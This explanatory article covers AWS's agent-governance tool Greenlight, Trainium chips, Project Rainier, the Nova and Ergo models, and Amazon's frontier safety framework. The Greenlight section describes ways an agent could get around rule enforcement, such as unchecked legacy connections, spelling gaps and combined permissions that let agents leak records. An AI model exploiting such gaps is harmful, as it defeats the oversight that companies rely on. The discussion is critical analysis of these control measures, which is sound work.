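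Checking an agent's tool calls is easier than checking a chatbot's answers, which have to be translated into logic before a solver can test them. A tool call already has a fixed form, with a name, labelled fields and values. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade report, the analyst Frank Dickson of Dickson Research says that logic handles such requests very well. Translation from English still matters when the model drafts the rules, but staff can review the rules before they are used.

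Dickson also notes that enforcing rules outside the agent wasn't new. AgentCore's Policy feature already did it, and Microsoft had released an open-source toolkit for it in April. In his view, Greenlight mainly added the analysis before the rules take effect. A solver checks the possible orders in which an agent could call its tools for any that would break a rule. It also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. For instance, an agent that can read customer records and send emails can leak those records.

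### Can an agent still break a rule?

Garman told the audience that the mathematics rules out "any way an agent can break a specified rule". In *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026), AWS director Preethi C N similarly promised "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent". This claim is reasonable for formal rules and actions that pass through the gateway, because the gateway applies a rule the same way every time and clever wording can't change the result.

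But the formal version of a rule may not capture what the company meant by it. Dickson reports from AWS's documentation that a rule written for one spelling doesn't apply to another, so a ban on payments to "Acme Ltd" would not cover "ACME Limited". The proof also relies on the tools' output. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the agent can pay a stranger without breaking the rule that it must check identity first. Greenlight also has no information about who is a manager unless a rule or a tool call supplies it.

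An action can also bypass the check. AWS says the gateway covers the tool traffic that passes through it, and warns in its Greenlight documentation that the permission analysis doesn't show whether an agent can reach some other gateway. If a company leaves an old connection to its payment system open, an agent could use it without its actions being checked against the company's rules.

Writing a complete set of rules is harder still. Dickson observes that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right, and that many companies leave part of their policy unwritten, known to a few experienced employees. Shashi Bellamkonda, a research director at Infotech quoted in the same report, adds that several departments have to agree on the rules first. The finance department can set a limit on refunds, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgment with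 upset customers. Bellamkonda also asks what happens when an agent tries something for which nobody has written a rule. Denial by default blocks a tool that nobody has approved, but it doesn't help much if staff have approved the refund tool and never thought of the three $90 refunds.

LoanLogics, an early user that sells software for auditing mortgages, wants to check its agents against the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. Garman told AWS's partner companies that customers "need your help" to use the new tools, and asked them to contribute their knowledge of each customer's business.

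Greenlight did not support multi-agent systems at launch, though AWS planned to add this. Multi-agent systems make the problem of combined permissions harder. In the coffee chain, one agent might read confidential sales figures while another writes to landlords. Neither could leak the figures alone, but together they could if the supervisor passed the figures from the first agent to the second. Checking each agent's permissions separately would miss this, so the analysis also has to cover the messages between agents.

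## What did Trainium2, Project Rainier and the Nova models add?

Each agent in the coffee-chain example runs a model at every step, so a team of agents costs far more to run than a chatbot that answers once. If every application uses inference, as Garman predicted, which uses are worthwhile will depend on the price of inference. Much of the keynote was therefore about making AI cheaper and letting customers choose among chips and models.

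Jassy used Amazon's experience to argue for both. In the passage Chiang transcribes, he said the cost of computing "really matters" once an application grows, and that the industry had built its applications mostly on one kind of chip. He also said he had expected nearly all of Amazon's developers to pick Anthropic's Claude models, which he considered the best. Many did, but others used Meta's Llama, Amazon's own models or ones they had built themselves. Garman offered Model Distillation as another way to save money, and said the small models it produces can cost 75% less to run than the large ones used to train them.

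### Trainium2 and its successors

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, and Nvidia dominates that market. Trainium2 is Amazon's alternative. The server AWS released at the keynote holds 16 Trainium2 chips. An UltraServer, then only in preview, joins four of these servers with fast connections so 64 chips can work as one machine. The largest models need this because they don't fit in one server's memory, and the chips that share a model must constantly exchange results.

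Amazon's press release puts the UltraServer's peak speed at 83.2 petaflops, or 83.2 quadrillion calculations a second. SiliconANGLE's *AWS details Project Rainier AI compute cluster* (2024) gives 332 petaflops for the same machine. The higher figure is for "sparse" operations, in which the chip saves work by skipping zeros.

AWS claimed that Trainium2 offered 30–40% better price performance than the GPU servers it rented out at the time. If so, a job that cost $100 on those servers would cost $71 to $77 on Trainium2. AWS did not name the workloads behind the figure. Customers with software written for Nvidia's chips would also have to pay engineers to adapt and test it, although AWS supplied tools to reduce that work. The comparison would soon be out of date, because Garman announced in the same talk that servers with Nvidia's new Blackwell chips would arrive early in 2025 and run up to 2.5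 times as fast as current GPUs.

The customers' figures were forecasts. Benoit Dupin of Apple said his company was in the early stages of evaluating Trainium2 and expected "up to 50% improvement in efficiency in pre-training", the first and largest phase of training a model. Poolside, which makes AI for programmers, expected to save 40% on future models.

Garman also previewed Trainium3, due in late 2025 with twice the computing power of Trainium2 and 40% better efficiency. AWS released it that December. Trainium3SR followed a year later and, according to Haranas (2026) in *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up*, splits the work between two chips. A Trainium3 chip processes the user's whole prompt, and a second chip with very fast built-in memory then generates the reply. Generating a reply is slow on ordinary AI chips because a model produces one token (a short piece of text) at a time.

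### Project Rainier

Project Rainier is a cluster of Trainium2 UltraServers that AWS built for Anthropic. The evening before Garman announced it in his keynote, Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, joined Peter DeSantis, a senior AWS executive, on stage to present the project. AWS published its written announcement on 3 December, the day of the keynote.

AWS promised that Project Rainier would have hundreds of thousands of chips and more than five times the exaflops Anthropic had used to train its then-current models. An exaflop is a measure of computing speed equal to 1,000 petaflops. At the same efficiency, five times the speed would let Anthropic finish the same training run in a fifth of the time, or a run five times as large in the same time, though the larger run would not make the model five times as good.

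AWS spread the cluster over several sites, which made it easier to find enough electricity. But data takes longer to travel between distant machines, according to SiliconANGLE. AWS reduced the delay with its own network device, which lets traffic bypass each server's operating system.

Rainier is good evidence that Trainium2 can work at a very large scale. It is weaker evidence that a customer with no ties to Amazon would choose the chip, because Amazon had by then invested $8 billion in Anthropic.

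The cluster was in use by late October 2025, with nearly 500,000 chips. Each chip has a peak of 1.3 petaflops, for a combined peak of about 650 exaflops. Amazon's article on the opening describes "tens of thousands" of UltraServers, but 500,000 chips would fill only about 7,800.

The article is also inconsistent about when Claude would be on more than a million Trainium2 chips. Its summary says "now", while the main text says by the end of the year. These chips are for both training and inference, so they may not all be part of Rainier, although Constellation Research's *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic* (2025) reports a million as the planned size of the cluster itself.

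Anthropic was meanwhile buying computing power from others, including Google, whose chips it also uses. In November 2025 it announced $50 billion of its own data centres with Fluidstack, due to open during 2026 (Anthropic, 2025). In August 2026 it arranged to rent more data centres from the investors Macquarie and GIC, who would pay to build them, according to *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026). By late 2026 Rainier was one of several large sources of computing power for Claude.

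### The Nova models

Jassy, not Garman, launched Amazon Nova. He said Amazon's developers had wanted faster and cheaper models that they could adapt to their own data, and that the outside model makers were receptive but busy. He counted six models:

| Model | Input | Output | On launch day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | Text | Text | Launched |
| Lite | Text, images, video | Text | Launched |
| Pro | Text, images, video | Text | Launched |
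| Premier | Text, images, video | Text | Promised for early 2025 |
| Canvas | Text, images | Images | Launched |
| Reel | Text, images | Six-second videos | Launched |

He said the text-producing models cost about 75% less than "the other leading models in Bedrock". Bedrock offered Claude and Llama but not OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Gemini, so the price comparison excluded two of the rivals he used in the quality comparison.

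Jassy also called Nova the fastest models the audience would see. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Amazon, 2025) reports measurements that don't support this. Nova Pro produced 100 tokens a second, well ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 57 but behind GPT-4o at 163. Micro, the fastest Nova model, produced 210, while a small version of Gemini produced 283.

### How a tie became "equal or better"

Jassy compared the models on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions, and gave these results:

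| Comparison | Benchmarks on which Nova was "equal or better" |
|---|---|
| Lite and GPT-4o mini | 17 of 19 |
| Lite and Gemini | 17 of 21 |
| Lite and Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10 of 12 |
| Pro and GPT-4o | 17 of 20 |
| Pro and Gemini | 16 of 21 |
| Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About half |

A benchmark has a limited number of questions, so a model's score depends partly on luck. Amazon expressed this as a 95% confidence interval. For a score S on N questions, the interval is

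S ± 1.96 × √(S(1 − S)/N)

Jassy told the audience that when two models' intervals overlapped, Amazon called them equal.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Nova Pro scored 46.9% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 55.1%, each plus or minus 4.6 points. The intervals overlap between 50.5% and 51.5%, so the models count as equal.

But two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is statistically significant. The margin of error for the difference is √(4.6² + 4.6²), or about 6.5 points. The gap is 8.2 points, so Gemini's lead would be significant in a standard test. Jassy's rule would have required a gap of more than 9.2 points.

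Counting results as "equal or better" credits every tie to Nova. Amazon's report compares Nova Pro with Gemini 1.5 Pro on eight general text benchmarks. By Jassy's rule, using raw scores for the two benchmarks that have no interval, each model won two and they tied on four, so each was equal or better on six. This way of counting favours a newcomer, which only has to avoid clearly losing. That is easier on a short benchmark because its intervals are wide.

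One of Nova Pro's two wins was on DROP, a reading test. According to Amazon's results table, Nova got six worked examples before the questions and Gemini got three. Amazon took many of the rival models' scores from reports by the companies that made them, so such differences were hard to avoid. Amazon published its method, and Jassy invited people to try to replicate the results. He also said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model in Pro's class.

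### Watermarks and dangerous capabilities

Canvas and Reel include the content moderation that Jassy mentioned on stage and watermarks that help people trace an image or video to its source. These are product safeguards, like Bedrock Guardrails, and do not measure whether a model could teach someone to make a weapon.

Amazon took up that question two months later in its Frontier Model Safety Framework, which it published for the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Amazon sets three thresholds in it:

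- **Weapons:** the model could enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Cyberattacks:** it could enable a moderately skilled person to find valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them.
- **AI research:** it could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose severe risks.

Amazon first tests the limits of what a model can do, using benchmarks, attacks by experts and studies of how much the model helps people compared with an internet search. If the model reaches a threshold, Amazon adds safeguards, tests them and promises not to release the model until the safeguards are adequate. Senior executives make the final decision, and no outside body can veto it.

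The thresholds are high. A model that automated most AI research but still needed a few people would not meet the third. All three concern what people might do with a model or what its research might lead to, and none covers a model that acts against its operators' wishes. The promise applies to public release, so Amazon could still internally use a model that had crossed a threshold.

Similar policies are common among large developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve of them, including Amazon's, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR also gave Amazon feedback on its draft policy.

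Nova Micro, Lite and Pro came out before the framework existed. Amazon's researchers later evaluated Premier in all three areas and concluded that it was safe to release. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), also at Amazon, did the same kind of evaluation for Nova 2 Lite, a second-generation model.

### Promised and delivered

| Jassy's promise | What Amazon released |
|---|---|
| Premier in the first quarter of 2025 | Premier, on 30 April 2025 |
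| A speech-to-speech model in the first quarter of 2025 | Nova Sonic, in April 2025 |
| An "any-to-any" model around mid-2025 | A preview of Nova 2 Omni, in December 2025 |
| Work on a second generation over the next year | Nova 2, in December 2025 |

Premier and Sonic were only weeks late. Omni, the any-to-any model, was about half a year late. Jassy had promised that it would both accept and produce text, speech, images and video. Omni accepted all four, but systems-analysis.ru's *Nova (Amazon)* lists only text and images as its output.

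Premier was Amazon's best model only briefly. In the Nova 2 technical report, Amazon found that the much smaller Nova 2 Lite beat it at multi-step problems and agent tasks, for a seventh of the cost. In July 2026, less than 20 months after the launch, Business Insider reported that Amazon had stopped actively developing Premier, Omni, Canvas and Reel. These included three of Jassy's original six models, among them both models with the safeguards he had described. Existing customers could keep using the four models for the time being, according to The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models*, but eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) noted that several had deadlines for removal from Bedrock.

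### Ergo

Amazon moved its effort to a new research group under Pieter Abbeel, a robotics and AI researcher. The group's first model, Ergo, came out on 1 December 2026. It is Amazon's first open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and run or modify it. Amazon designed it for programming and agents that work on long tasks.

Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion of them for each token, which keeps it cheap to run. *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026) gives its price on Bedrock as $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Ergo generates more than 400 tokens a second on Trainium3. With Trainium3SR it reaches 2,200, according to *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026), but AWS offers that speed only in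 a limited preview and has not set a price.

*Introducing Amazon Ergo* (Amazon, 2026) compares Ergo with open and closed models. Its closest open rival is the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ergo beat Kimi on all three of Amazon's internal benchmarks but on only one of the nine public ones. Amazon considers the internal tests more objective because it kept their data out of Ergo's training, but outsiders can't rerun them.

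The best closed models are still well ahead on most of the tests. On Amazon's internal programming benchmark, Ergo scored 65.4%, against 80.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 85.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. On the longest tasks it scored 20.5%, while Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 72.6%. The price advantage also looks smaller than the one Jassy advertised in 2024. Ergo cost $1.41 per programming task, about 11% less than Kimi's $1.58, though it finished in two-thirds of the time.

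Customers can run Ergo, Amazon's open-weight model, outside Bedrock, which they could not do with Nova. Few companies own a machine that can hold it, though, because its parameters alone need 1.1 terabytes of memory at one byte each. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch's observation that Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips, so it was unclear how easily it would run elsewhere.

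Releasing the weights also limits Amazon's safeguards. Amazon can filter harmful requests on Bedrock, but it can't make someone who has downloaded Ergo keep the filter, or recall the copies if it later finds a dangerous capability. Testing before release therefore matters much more for an open model.
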